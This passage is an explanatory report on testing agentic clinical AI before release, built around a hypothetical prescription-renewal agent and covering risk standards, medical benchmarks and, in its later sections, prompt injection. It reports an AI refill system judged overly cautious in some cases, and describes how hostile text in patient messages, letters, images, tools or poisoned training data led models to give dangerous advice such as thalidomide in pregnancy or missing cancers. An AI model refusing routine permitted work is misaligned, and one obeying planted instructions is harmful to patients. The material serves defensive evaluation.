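# Testing agentic clinical AI before release: accuracy, resistance to manipulation and the standards that could require both

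## What is agentic clinical AI, and what does assurance before release mean?

Agentic clinical AI is software that uses a large language model to carry out several steps of a clinical task, such as checking a patient's record and then renewing a prescription. A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of writing to predict the next fragment of a text, and it composes an answer by making one such prediction after another. The same model can summarise a discharge letter, write computer code or answer a question about a drug. Companies that sell clinical products usually add their own instructions, data connections and checks to a foundation model, which is a general-purpose model that another company has made. They seldom train a model from scratch.

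By itself, a language model only produces text. Engineers turn it into an agent by wrapping ordinary code around it. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call this code the harness in *Agentic Large Language Models*. Suppose a patient asks for more metformin, a diabetes drug that leaves the body through the kidneys. The harness puts the request into the model's input, together with the rules of the task and a list of available tools. The model answers with a tool call, a request to other software, in this case for the patient's medication list. The harness runs the call and adds the list to the input. The model then requests the latest kidney test. If that test is recent and normal, the next call sends a renewal to the pharmacy, but if it is two years old, the next call puts the case in a clinician's queue. The loop runs without anyone having to prompt each step, until the model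 reports the task finished or the harness stops it.

Because the model chooses each step after reading the result of the last one, nobody can specify the whole path in advance. CHAI's *Agentic AI*, a testing framework from a US coalition of health-care and technology organisations, advises evaluators to compare an agent's plan with expert review or with a set of acceptable plans, since there may be no single correct one. Whatever the agent reads also enters the same input as its rules, which allows prompt injection, where the model wrongly treats text it reads as an instruction to follow.

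### From answering to acting

A chatbot asked whether metformin suits someone with weak kidneys will answer from its training or from a reference text. A wrong answer harms nobody until a person acts on it. An agent given the same question can open the patient's record, find the kidney test and send the prescription. CHAI's framework follows this distinction. It covers agents that use tools over several steps, keep a memory or execute actions in a workflow, and it excludes basic chatbots that do not act on external systems.

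*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a chapter for leaders of academic hospitals, describes a range of clinical AI, from a scribe that drafts notes for a clinician to sign, to a tool that sorts messages, to a system that writes to the medication list. Risk does not simply rise across this range, and the chapter treats the delay between an action and its discovery as the variable to watch. For example, an agent that submits treatment requests to insurers does not handle drug orders, but its mistake enters another organisation's system before anyone at the hospital looks at it. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has asked whether autonomous multi-step action, use of external tools and fewer chances for human review call for extra evaluation.

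People in the field disagree about how much a clinical agent should do without a clinician's approval. Dinc and Ardic, in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, reserve the word "agent" for supervised support, in which a clinician explicitly approves every high-impact decision. Others want agents to make routine decisions without that approval, and one American state is already preparing for this.

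### An agent that renews prescriptions

A hypothetical hospital wants an agent to renew repeat prescriptions for its outpatients. It buys the agent from a manufacturer that built it on another company's foundation model. Within set limits, the agent sends renewals to the pharmacy without asking a clinician first.

| | The renewal agent |
|---|---|
| Can read | Medication list and dispensing history; laboratory results; blood pressure and heart rate; diagnoses, allergies and past drug reactions; clinic notes, discharge summaries and letters from other providers; the patient's messages |
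| Can write | A renewal of an existing prescription at the same dose for 30, 60 or 90 days; a note in the record; a message to the patient; a case in the clinician's queue |
| Cannot do | Start a drug, change a dose, or renew controlled drugs, injectables or short courses of antibiotics |
| Must pass to a clinician | Any case with a missing or outdated test that the drug requires; records that contradict each other; a warning sign such as unusual bleeding on a blood thinner; a new diagnosis or pregnancy that affects the drug; doubt about the patient's identity |

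These limits are adapted from a real pilot. In early 2026, the company Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs in Utah. The *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, allows renewals of the same three lengths and rules out new prescriptions, controlled substances and changes to treatment. For three drugs that raise the risk of bleeding, the office proposed in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that the system ask about bleeding, neurological symptoms, interacting drugs and planned procedures before each refill. The system would send the case to a physician if the patient answered "yes" to any question.

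The invented agent reads the full hospital record, whereas Utah's agent, Doctronic, can work from a pharmacy dispensing record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged that a full record could support a better-informed decision, since it may show declining kidney function or a drug that a specialist has stopped. The office still decided not to require access to it, partly because the pilot already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring and because many ordinary refills are approved with no more information than a dispensing record provides. Full access helps the invented agent renew prescriptions correctly, but it also exposes the agent to many more documents written by other people.

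The hospital can enforce the "cannot do" row more reliably with software permissions than with instructions to the model. The model may fail to follow an instruction not to prescribe opioids, but software that accepts no opioid orders from it will block them whatever it writes. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends this kind of control, which it calls least privilege and defines as giving an agent access only to what its task needs. Its table of permissions is stricter than the invented hospital's. An agent can read records without approval, but a clinician must approve each clinical order and each change to a medication list. Utah's pilot began with that approval rule but relaxes it in later phases. In the second phase, the company will check a 10% sample of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

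### Harm, hazard and risk

*Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), the international standard usually called ISO 14971, defines terms that medical-device makers already use to describe what could go wrong. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is one that exposes somebody to a hazard. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

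In the metformin case, the hazard is a drug that failing kidneys cannot clear. The hazardous situation begins when the patient takes the tablets, and the harm is a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. To use invented numbers, if the agent makes 40,000 renewals a year and one in 2,000 puts a patient in this situation, there will be 20 such situations a year. If one in 50 of them ends in a hospital admission, the hospital should expect 0.4 admissions a year, or two every five years. Whether that is tolerable depends on how severe the admissions are and how many patients would otherwise have run out of a drug they need.

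These terms are hard to apply to software that only supplies information. *Hazard and hazardous situation*, a guide by the consultancy Johner Institute, points out that a wrong display contributes to injury only indirectly, as one link in a chain of causes. With a chatbot, one of the later links is a person who might notice the mistake. The renewal agent removes that person from most cases, so the same error can cause harm in fewer steps.

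ISO 14971 is broad enough to cover manipulation. Its process applies to risks from data and systems security, and ISO asks manufacturers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which may be intentional. But the standard doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. Each manufacturer has to set its own objective criteria, so two makers of renewal agents could both follow the standard and accept very different levels of risk.

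### Verification, validation and assurance

Verification means checking whether the manufacturer built the system to its specification, while validation means checking whether the system serves its intended use, which is defined by the stated task, users, patients and setting. FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) distinguishes the two, although the agency notes that many engineers use the words interchangeably.

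Suppose the renewal agent's specification requires a kidney test from the past 12 months before any metformin renewal. A tester can verify this with records whose tests are 11, 12 and 13 months old. The agent may pass every time and still fail validation, because the specification doesn't require it to check clinic letters. If a specialist has written in one of those letters that the patient should stop metformin, the agent would miss the advice and renew the drug, as its specification allows.

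Neither activity has a clear end point, because a developer "cannot test forever", in FDA's words, and it is hard to know how much evidence is enough. In 2002 the agency called for a "level of confidence" that rises with the danger the software poses. It also warned that testing alone usually cannot establish that confidence, and that even a small change to the software can have effects elsewhere in the system. Of 242 software-related recalls between 1992 and 1998, 192 came from defects that manufacturers introduced when they changed a product after its first release. A release decision therefore applies to one version of the renewal agent and needs to be reconsidered if the developer replaces the underlying foundation model.

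The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses an international standard's definition of assurance: "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". The claim has to come first, and it must be specific enough to test. A tester would know what evidence to collect for "The agent renews metformin for this hospital's adult outpatients only when a kidney test from the past year permits it", whereas "The agent is safe" is too vague to support or refute. An assurance case sets out such claims with the evidence for each, so that somebody outside the company can check the reasoning.

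### Laws, standards and certificates

A law is binding, and the state can punish those who break it. A consensus standard is a technical document agreed on by a committee of manufacturers, clinicians, regulators and other interested parties. AAMI's *Medical devices—Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), the American edition of ISO 14971, describes all AAMI standards as voluntary. "Shall" marks what a user must do to conform, and "should" marks a recommendation. A manufacturer may sell a product that follows neither, unless a regulator or a buyer has adopted the standard.

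Regulators do adopt standards. Since February 2026, FDA's regulation has incorporated ISO 13485, a standard for manufacturers' quality systems. England's requirement is weaker. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, health bodies must "have regard to" two safety standards for health IT, one for manufacturers and one for the organisations that deploy their systems. Parliament has since created a power to require full compliance, which will probably be used for future editions of the standards.

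Certification is a written statement by an independent body that a product or organisation meets a named standard. In accreditation, an authority examines a certifier or test laboratory and confirms that it is competent to do the work. A certificate covers only what the standard requires. If a standard for clinical agents required a documented risk process but not a test of resistance to manipulation, an agent could be certified without that test.

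### Who decides on release

The manufacturer decides first, and it is responsible for the whole product. FDA has long held device makers responsible for the software they buy as well as the software they write, and that principle looks likely to extend to foundation models. In an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, FDA raised the idea that model developers could file confidential information with the agency for device makers to cite. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that such a filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that device makers would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness themselves. The maker of the renewal agent has probably never seen how its foundation model was trained, so much of its evidence must come from testing the finished product.

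A regulator decides next, but only for some products and in some places. In Utah the decision fell to a state office that can relax existing rules for a limited time. According to Fierce Healthcare, the state's medical licensing board said it learned of the pilot only after the system was live. In April the board called for an immediate suspension, but the office kept the pilot going and set up a working group with the board.

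The deploying organisation makes the final decision about whether to use the system. *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026) explains that in England the manufacturer must hand over its clinical safety case, and the hospital must then assess the risks of using the system in its own setting. CHAI's *Definitions* likewise place a pilot before general use and leave the final choice to the health system. The hospital's assessment can find problems that the manufacturer's could not. For example, the manufacturer may have tested the renewal agent with laboratory results that arrive within minutes, while the hospital's results arrive overnight, so the agent would renew a drug based on the previous day's kidney results.

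### Accuracy, robustness and security

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the system gives the right answer or takes the right action. Robustness means that it keeps doing so under difficult conditions that nobody created to cause harm, such as a missing result or two documents that disagree. Security means that it resists people who try to make it fail or to get something they should not have. One definition of assurance collected by NIST requires all three, which it describes as functions that perform correctly, protection against unintentional errors, and resistance to intentional penetration or bypass.

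If the renewal agent handles 1,000 test requests with complete, consistent records and matches a panel of clinicians on 970 of them, its accuracy is 97%. If none of those records contained conflicting information, that score doesn't predict what the agent will do for a patient whose medication list still shows metformin although last month's clinic letter says to stop it. Someone could also plant text in an outside letter that leads the agent to renew a drug when it should have passed the request to a clinician. If one of the 970 successful test cases had contained that letter, the score would have fallen only to 96.9%. A rare failure barely changes an average over ordinary cases, but an attacker who finds the failure can repeat it at will.

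Utah's pilot has produced evidence on both accuracy and resistance to manipulation. Over its first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, Fierce Healthcare reports. They judged the AI overly cautious in 31% of the remaining cases, or about 9% of all requests. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so these figures are an early indication of accuracy at best. An outside red team, hired to make the system fail, found potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy judged that the pilot's safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users, and about three months in, it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. A licensed practitioner was still authorising every prescription at that point, so the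 absence of such reports reflects the combined performance of the AI and the practitioner.

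## What do medical accuracy benchmarks show, and what do they miss?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a rule for scoring the answers. Every model gets the same cases, so a developer can compare a new model with last year's or a competitor's in an afternoon. The maker of the hypothetical renewal agent would probably look at these scores first when choosing a foundation model. Most medical benchmarks score a model's answers, but a newer group scores the actions agents take in simulated health records.

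### From examination questions to simulated patients

The simplest medical benchmarks reuse multiple-choice examination questions. A program compares the model's chosen letter with the answer key, and the score is the percentage of matches. Marking is easy and leaves little room for dispute, but the list of options gives the model help that it would not get from a patient. A model that guesses at random among ten options will be right 10% of the time, and one with a vague idea may recognise the correct disease in the list. Researchers can measure that help by testing the same cases with and without the options. *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* used the same case descriptions word for word, but removed the options and asked both models for a diagnosis in free text.

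Free-text answers need a more detailed marking scheme. HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, uses a separate rubric for each conversation. According to *Medmarks* (2026), which describes a suite of open medical benchmarks, 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote these rubrics, which contain 48,562 criteria in total. A language model then grades each answer against the criteria for that conversation.

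Suppose a clinician asks whether a patient whose kidney filtration rate has fallen to 28 should stay on metformin. A rubric might give 10 points for advising the clinician to stop the drug, 5 for asking whether the fall was sudden and 5 for suggesting an alternative, and subtract 10 for advising a higher dose. An answer that recommends stopping and names an alternative earns 15 of the 20 available points, or 75%.

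Simulated diagnosis tests more, because the model has to find the facts before it can reason about them. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 teaching cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into a benchmark called SDBench. The model sees two or three sentences about a patient. It can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis. A second language model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case and releases a finding only when the first model requests it.

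The published cases don't include every result a player might request. In early trials the gatekeeper answered such requests with "Not Available", which inadvertently revealed that the player had departed from the expected path, so the developers had it invent a plausible result instead. Physicians then reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight as potentially problematic and concluded that none had given away the diagnosis.

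Details like these affect scores. In MedR-Bench, another benchmark, the simulator sends a stock sentence when it has no relevant test result, and the model gets at most five responses. *Case Mix and Protocol Constraints in Diagnostic Language Model Conversations* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) points out that when a model stops asking questions depends on the simulator's replies and the rules of the exercise as well as on the model. An overall score combines all three influences.

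### One case, graded

Microsoft's October 2026 study in Science used SDBench to test the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, recounts one case. The patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. OpenAI's GPT-5, working alone, focused on nerve disease, ordered a series of tests and settled on an explanation that combined several factors.

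MAI-DxO has one foundation model play five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of three likely diseases, and the second picks tests. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to low-value tests, and the fifth checks the reasoning for inconsistencies. In one case, the system connected a patient's bleeding gums and lost teeth to a past gastric bypass and a diet with little fruit, then ordered a vitamin C test that confirmed scurvy.

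A third language model, the judge, scores the final diagnosis on a five-point scale that physicians wrote. The table below applies the scale from Nori and colleagues to invented answers, assuming the reference diagnosis is "scurvy caused by a poor diet after gastric bypass".

| Score | Meaning | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Matches the reference or is more specific | Scurvy caused by a poor diet after gastric bypass |
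| 4 | Right disease with a minor omission; treatment would hardly change | Scurvy, with no cause given |
| 3 | Right general category with a major error; further tests or the outlook would change | Malnutrition after gastric bypass |
| 2 | Superficial overlap only | Peripheral neuropathy |
| 1 | No meaningful overlap; likely to lead to harmful care | Parkinson's disease |

A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct. That puts the pass mark roughly where treatment would change, which is clinically sensible, but it counts all wrong answers equally, regardless of how much harm they could cause. A doctor who wrongly diagnosed malnutrition might prescribe supplements that happen to contain vitamin C, whereas one who wrongly diagnosed Parkinson's disease might give the wrong drugs for months.

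The judge seems fairly reliable. Physicians independently graded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with its verdict on five. In four of those, they thought it had been too strict.

### The strongest results so far

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* announced the Science study on 22 October 2026. The table gives the study's results on the 304 journal cases, as 凤凰网 reports them. The costs are estimates of what the visits and tests would cost in the United States.

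| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO with GPT-5 | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO on a limited budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| Physicians with reference materials | 36% | $4,725 |

The researchers also built simulations from 325 emergency department admission records, which are more typical of hospital work. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 80.3% of these cases and the physicians 46.8%.

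Most of the lead over physicians came from the foundation model. The five-role arrangement added 4.3 percentage points to GPT-5's score, or about 13 of the 304 cases, and cut the cost by a third. A manufacturer that builds on somebody else's model should therefore expect its product's accuracy to change when that model does.

The physicians' score depends heavily on the conditions of the test. Without reference materials, they were right in about 22% of the journal cases, so access to references added about 14 points. They were also mostly generalists working alone, and in practice many would have referred such patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues ask whether a system with such broad knowledge should be compared with a single doctor or a hospital team, but nobody has yet compared one with a team on SDBench. A baseline drawn from few physicians can also be too uncertain to be of much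 use. In *AgentClinic*, which turns examination questions into simulated consultations, the human baseline came from three physicians and was 54%, plus or minus 28.5 points.

The best systems also outscore doctors on rubric-graded tests. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) introduced HealthBench Professional, which covers tasks from clinical work. Physicians in the matching specialty provided the human baseline, writing answers with unlimited time and web access but no AI. They scored 43.7, according to Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*, a public leaderboard. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians, which runs on the same model, scored 59. By late May 2026, MDIA led the leaderboard with 62.7.

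An answer can be medically correct and still lose points for leaving out something the rubric's writers wanted, so a score of 43.7 does not mean that the physicians were wrong more than half the time. The scoring also subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so a 4,000-character answer loses about 6 points.

OpenAI also has a conflict of interest, since it made the benchmark, the model that grades the answers and two of the systems near the top. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* raises a similar concern about the original HealthBench. The article covers a comparison by NYU Langone researchers, who found that general-purpose models outperformed two specialist tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI.

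Even with these reservations, the results support the claim that the best systems name a patient's disease far more often than a generalist working alone, when the patient has a disease that can explain the symptoms and every question gets an accurate reply. That is evidence of knowledge and reasoning, but it gives much less support to a claim like "The agent renews metformin only when a recent kidney test permits it", because none of these tests involved renewing a prescription.

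### Leaked questions and full marks

Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers appear in a model's training data. Medical exams are a likely candidate, since EMARKETER notes that the public datasets behind leading models include them. Suppose a model can solve 80% of a benchmark's 1,000 questions without having seen them, but 200 were in its training data and it gets all of those right. It will score 84%, the same as a better model that had seen none of the questions and solved 84% of them.

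Nori and colleagues checked for this in 2025. They hid the 56 most recent cases from their own development team until the system's design was final, and the journal had published most of those cases after the tested models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the 248 older cases, which is good evidence that memorization did not produce the 2025 results. A model trained in 2026 may well have 2025 cases in its training data, so anyone who repeats the check needs newer ones.

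Developers can also fit a system to a test without any leak, by repeatedly adjusting it and checking the score. Wizwand lists four versions of MDIA from May 2026, with scores rising from 52.2 to 62.7. The later versions may give better advice, but scores would also rise if the developers had only learned what these rubrics reward. An outsider would need fresh cases to tell which happened.

Benchmarks also become saturated. Once the best models score close to 100%, more and more of the remaining errors come from ambiguous questions and mistakes in the answer key, so the benchmark no longer separates a good model from a better one. In 2025, Nori and colleagues already considered the existing multiple-choice benchmarks saturated. HealthBench delays saturation with a subset of 1,000 hard examples, on which the leading models then scored below 32%.

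By spring 2026, tests of clinical reasoning had the same problem. A team at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested OpenAI's o1 series, by then well over a year old, in six experiments, including second opinions on 76 real emergency cases. *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* (Angelo, 2026) included the phrase "We're already at the ceiling" in its headline.

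A benchmark that scores only the final diagnosis can miss weaknesses earlier in the diagnostic process. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes an April 2026 study of 21 models on 29 standard cases. Every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but the models did poorly at differential diagnosis, the list of possible diseases that a doctor draws up early on to decide what to rule out. This weakness matters for an agent that may have to act while facts are still missing.

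### The patients who are missing

Most of the 304 journal cases in SDBench involve unusual illnesses. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark includes no healthy people or people with harmless complaints, so they could not measure false positives, where a system diagnoses a disease the person doesn't have.

A benchmark that contains only sick patients can't measure false alarms, even though these can outnumber correct ones. Suppose 1,000 people see a doctor about tiredness and 10 of them have a serious disease. A system that detects 80% of serious disease will find 8 of the 10. If it also raises a false alarm for 5% of the other 990, it will wrongly tell about 50 people that they may be seriously ill, and about six of every seven alarms will be false. Microsoft's 325 emergency cases are a real improvement, but they come from admission records, so they probably still leave out most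 people whom a doctor would examine and send home.

The information in these benchmarks is also unusually consistent. SDBench's gatekeeper has the whole case file, replies accurately and keeps any result it invents consistent with the rest of the file. Contradictions are therefore rare by design, but the renewal agent has to handle them in real records. HealthBench has a similar weakness, since a language model wrote most of its conversations from situations that physicians had listed, and the developers then filtered out inconsistent ones.

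Real records reduce this problem but do not remove it. The 76 emergency cases in the Harvard study came from actual patients, but the model gave second opinions and did not make decisions in real time or manage patients. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, pointed this out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. He praised the paper but objected to the press release's claim that the model had beaten doctors in emergency room decisions.

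### The same model in someone's hands

Most benchmarks test the model alone, but in a clinic a person usually decides what to tell it and what to do with the answer. The two together can perform quite differently from the model alone.

In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) tested how AMIE, a Google model built for diagnosis, affected clinicians' diagnoses of 302 difficult published cases. Two of the study's 20 clinicians read each case and first listed possible diagnoses unaided. McDuff and colleagues then randomly gave one of them search engines and standard medical resources, and the other the same resources plus AMIE. The researchers measured whether the correct diagnosis appeared among the first ten on the list.

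Clinicians found the correct diagnosis in 44.4% of cases with search and 51.7% with AMIE, while AMIE alone found it in 59.1%. Clinicians who used the model therefore gained only about half of its advantage over clinicians with search. Models have improved a great deal since then, and these gaps have surely changed. Still, a hospital that buys a tool for its clinicians will get the combined performance, which nobody could have predicted here from the model's score alone.

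The group with search engines is important to this design. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 physicians diagnosed 40 cases, looked at a model's suggestions and diagnosed the same cases again that day. Without a comparison group, such a study can't separate the model's help from the benefit of seeing the cases a second time.

The renewal agent mostly works without a clinician, but it still depends on patients for information. Before it refills a blood thinner, it might ask about bleeding. A patient with black stools may not know that they can be a sign of gut bleeding and may honestly answer "no". The agent could then reason correctly from a false answer. SDBench would not reveal this weakness, because its gatekeeper always interprets the question correctly.

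### The case for shared benchmarks

Defenders of benchmarks can accept all of this and still argue that nothing else is as practical. Nori and colleagues put the cost of running the model at about $0.15 per case, or less than $50 for all 304. Their physicians spent about 150 hours producing 764 diagnoses. A manufacturer can rerun a benchmark overnight whenever its supplier updates the foundation model, and a sudden drop in its score would be a useful warning. Shared cases also make comparisons possible. The SDBench team tested 15 models from several companies under identical conditions. A buyer could learn little if each company had tested its own product on its own cases.

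Benchmarks are useful for rejecting models. A foundation model that does badly on basic questions about drugs and kidneys is a poor choice for a renewal agent, and a manufacturer can find that out for a few dollars. A high score is weaker evidence that a model is suitable, because the model may still fail in ways the benchmark doesn't cover.

Organisers can prevent most contamination by keeping test sets private or regularly refreshing them with new cases, and they can also delay saturation if the new cases are harder. Either approach would also make comparisons with humans fairer. Nori and colleagues barred their physicians from using search engines partly because the answers were online. With unpublished cases, the physicians could have used search engines as usual.

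But keeping a test set private prevents outside experts from checking its answer key for mistakes, and a question sent to a company's servers is no longer secret from that company. Secrecy also doesn't fix a benchmark's other limits. A private set of tidy cases with rare diseases is just as unrepresentative as a public one. A hospital could do better by drawing private cases from its own records, including ordinary requests and files that contradict themselves. To learn how clinicians or patients use the system, it would still have to observe them.

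### What an average leaves out

Deliberate tampering is harder to fit into this kind of testing. If *a* is a system's accuracy on ordinary cases, *b* its accuracy on cases that someone has altered to mislead it, and *q* the share of altered cases in the test, then:

score = (1 − *q*) × *a* + *q* × *b*

Examination questions and SDBench cases contain no tampering, so *q* is zero and *b* drops out of the equation. Two renewal agents could both score 97% even if one ignores a planted instruction 99 times in 100 and the other obeys it every time. Another 10,000 ordinary cases would give a more precise estimate of *a* but no information about *b*.

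HealthBench Professional is a partial exception. Hicks and colleagues report that in about a third of its examples, physicians were deliberately trying to make a model fail. But a single average can hide poor performance on those examples. A system that scores 59 overall might score 59 on both kinds of example, or 75 on the ordinary ones and 27 on the adversarial ones. Anyone deciding whether to release it would need to see the two scores separately. A test of chat answers also doesn't measure how an agent responds to instructions planted in the documents it reads. And an attacker who can poison a model's training data may be able to make it misbehave on chosen cases without changing its benchmark scores.

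## How can a clinical agent be manipulated, and how often does it work?

Anyone who can get a clinical agent to read their text has some chance of changing what it does, because the foundation model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from information. In published tests on medical tasks, attack success rates have ranged from near zero to 100%, depending on the model, the attacker's goal and how the hostile text reaches the agent.

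### Attackers and their ways in

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) lists cybercriminals, blackmailers, malicious insiders and political actors as potential attackers of hospital AI. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adds organisations with a commercial interest, such as drug companies and health-care providers. The hypothetical renewal agent would also face a more ordinary attacker, a patient who wants more tablets without waiting for a blood test.

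An attacker's potential gain depends on the agent's permissions. A drug company would gain little by manipulating an agent that cannot start a drug or switch brands. An impatient patient wants something the agent does routinely, so its permissions already allow it.

The table lists the channels through which hostile content could reach the renewal agent. The examples are invented.

| Channel | Who could use it | Possible effect on the renewal agent |
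|---|---|---|
| The patient's messages | The patient, or anyone using the patient's account | It skips a required check |
| Incoming documents and images | The patient, an outside clinic, or someone posing as one | It follows text hidden in a scanned letter |
| Retrieved literature | Anyone who can edit a source that the agent searches | It applies a false rule about how often to test the kidneys |
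| Tool results and descriptions | A software supplier, or an intruder in its systems | It accepts an added "policy" as the hospital's own |
| Stored memory | Anyone whose earlier conversation the agent has saved | It relies on a false fact weeks later |
| Other agents | Whoever has manipulated one of them | It believes that a clinician has already approved the case |
| Client software | The maker of a malicious browser extension or app | It receives a message that the patient did not write |
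| Training data | Anyone who can alter the data or the model before purchase | It mishandles one drug for every patient |

### Direct injection, indirect injection and poisoning

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the hostile instruction. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get around a model's safeguards, for example by presenting a forbidden request as fiction. The two often occur together. In indirect prompt injection, the hostile text is in something the agent reads, such as a letter or a web page, and the user is usually innocent.

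In a poisoning attack, someone corrupts the training data or alters the model's internal numbers before anyone uses the product, and the fault remains until somebody replaces the model. The three attacks differ in reach. A patient who injects instructions directly will normally affect only their own care, if the software keeps patients' records separate. A tampered guideline can affect every patient whose case leads the agent to it, and a poisoned foundation model can affect every hospital that buys a product built on it.

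Some cases fall between these types. If a malicious browser extension changes a patient's message on its way to the agent, the model receives what looks like direct injection, but the patient is the victim. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) points out that ordinary data tampering can also turn into injection, because data and instructions share the same prompt. Someone who breaks into a laboratory database could change a kidney result or leave an instruction in the comment field beside it.

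A patient who lies to the agent, for example by hiding bleeding, gives it false information rather than an instruction, and could mislead a human clinician in the same way.

### Attacks on medical advice

Lee, Jun and colleagues ran the best-known experiment, published in JAMA Network Open in December 2025 as *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*. They wrote 12 scenarios in which a patient asks a chatbot for advice. In the mildest, the attack tried to make the model recommend red ginseng for diabetes or high blood pressure, and in the worst, thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, for a pregnant woman with nausea.

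Each conversation had six turns. The researchers' software added the hostile text to the patient's third message, and the model gave its main recommendation at turn four. After a question about safety, the researchers checked at turn six whether the model still gave the bad advice. They ran every scenario three times on each of three lightweight models, which are cheaper and less capable than a company's best. This produced 108 attacked conversations, and they ran another 108 without the attack as controls.

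| Model | Unsafe advice at turn four | Unsafe advice at turn six |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| All attacked conversations | 102 of 108 (94.4%) | 75 of 108 (69.4%) |

Only 4 of the 108 controls (3.7%) contained unsafe advice at turn four, so the attack clearly caused the failures. Its effect is harder to isolate at turn six. In the opioid scenarios, 18 of 36 attacked conversations still contained the bad recommendation, but so did 10 of 36 controls, where the models had drifted into mildly inappropriate advice without an attacker.

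The paper also has a mistake in its results by level of harm, probably because two labels were swapped. It lists four "high" harm scenarios and five "extremely high" harm scenarios, with nine attacked conversations per scenario, so the totals should be 36 and 45. Instead, it reports 42 successful attacks out of 45 for high harm and 33 out of 36 for extremely high harm. Claude 3 Haiku resisted all three thalidomide attacks and three attacks in the cough scenarios. These account for all six failed attacks and give corrected results of 33 out of 36 for high harm and 42 out of 45 for extremely high harm. The correction raises the success rate for extremely high harm from 91.7% to 93.3% and does not change the overall result.

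In October 2025, the team tried the thalidomide scenario on three flagship models, using a refined attack that simulated malicious code in the patient's browser. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave the unsafe recommendation in all five attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in four of five. None of the models did so without the attack. This shows that an attack can make a strong general-purpose model ignore a well-known contraindication. But the test covered only one scenario, repeated five times per model, so it provides very little evidence of how often such models fail across the range of requests a clinic receives.

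A recommendation can also be wrong without being very dangerous. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026), a benchmark of medical prompt injection, tested 13 models whose weights anyone can download and graded the harm in each answer from 0 to 4. Depending on the model, 64% to 98% of answers reached grade 3 or above when the attack was in the user's question, and 2% to 64% did when it was in a retrieved document.

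The measured success rate of attacks through documents depends heavily on the threshold chosen. One model, Qwen-2.5 32B, gave answers of at least grade 2 in 59.4% of these cases but reached grade 3 in only 1.6%. A manufacturer could truthfully report either number as its attack success rate. Models with extra medical training were no safer as a group, and several were among the worst.

The absolute rates in *MPIB* are probably somewhat too high. *MPIB* used a language model as the grader and counted its unusable verdicts, about a quarter of the total, as unsafe. It also gave the tested model a poisoned document every time, whereas a real attacker would first have to get the agent to retrieve it.

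### Instructions hidden in images and guidelines

Clusmann and colleagues tested whether instructions inside a medical image could make an AI model miss a cancer. They took images from 18 patients with confirmed malignant lesions, including scans, endoscopy pictures, skin photographs and tissue slides, and asked four models to describe them. Across 594 attacks, they put the instruction in the written prompt, in the image itself or in a different image shown just before. The text in the image was sometimes in tiny or low-contrast letters that a radiologist would easily overlook.

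| Model | Lesions missed without attack | Lesions missed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
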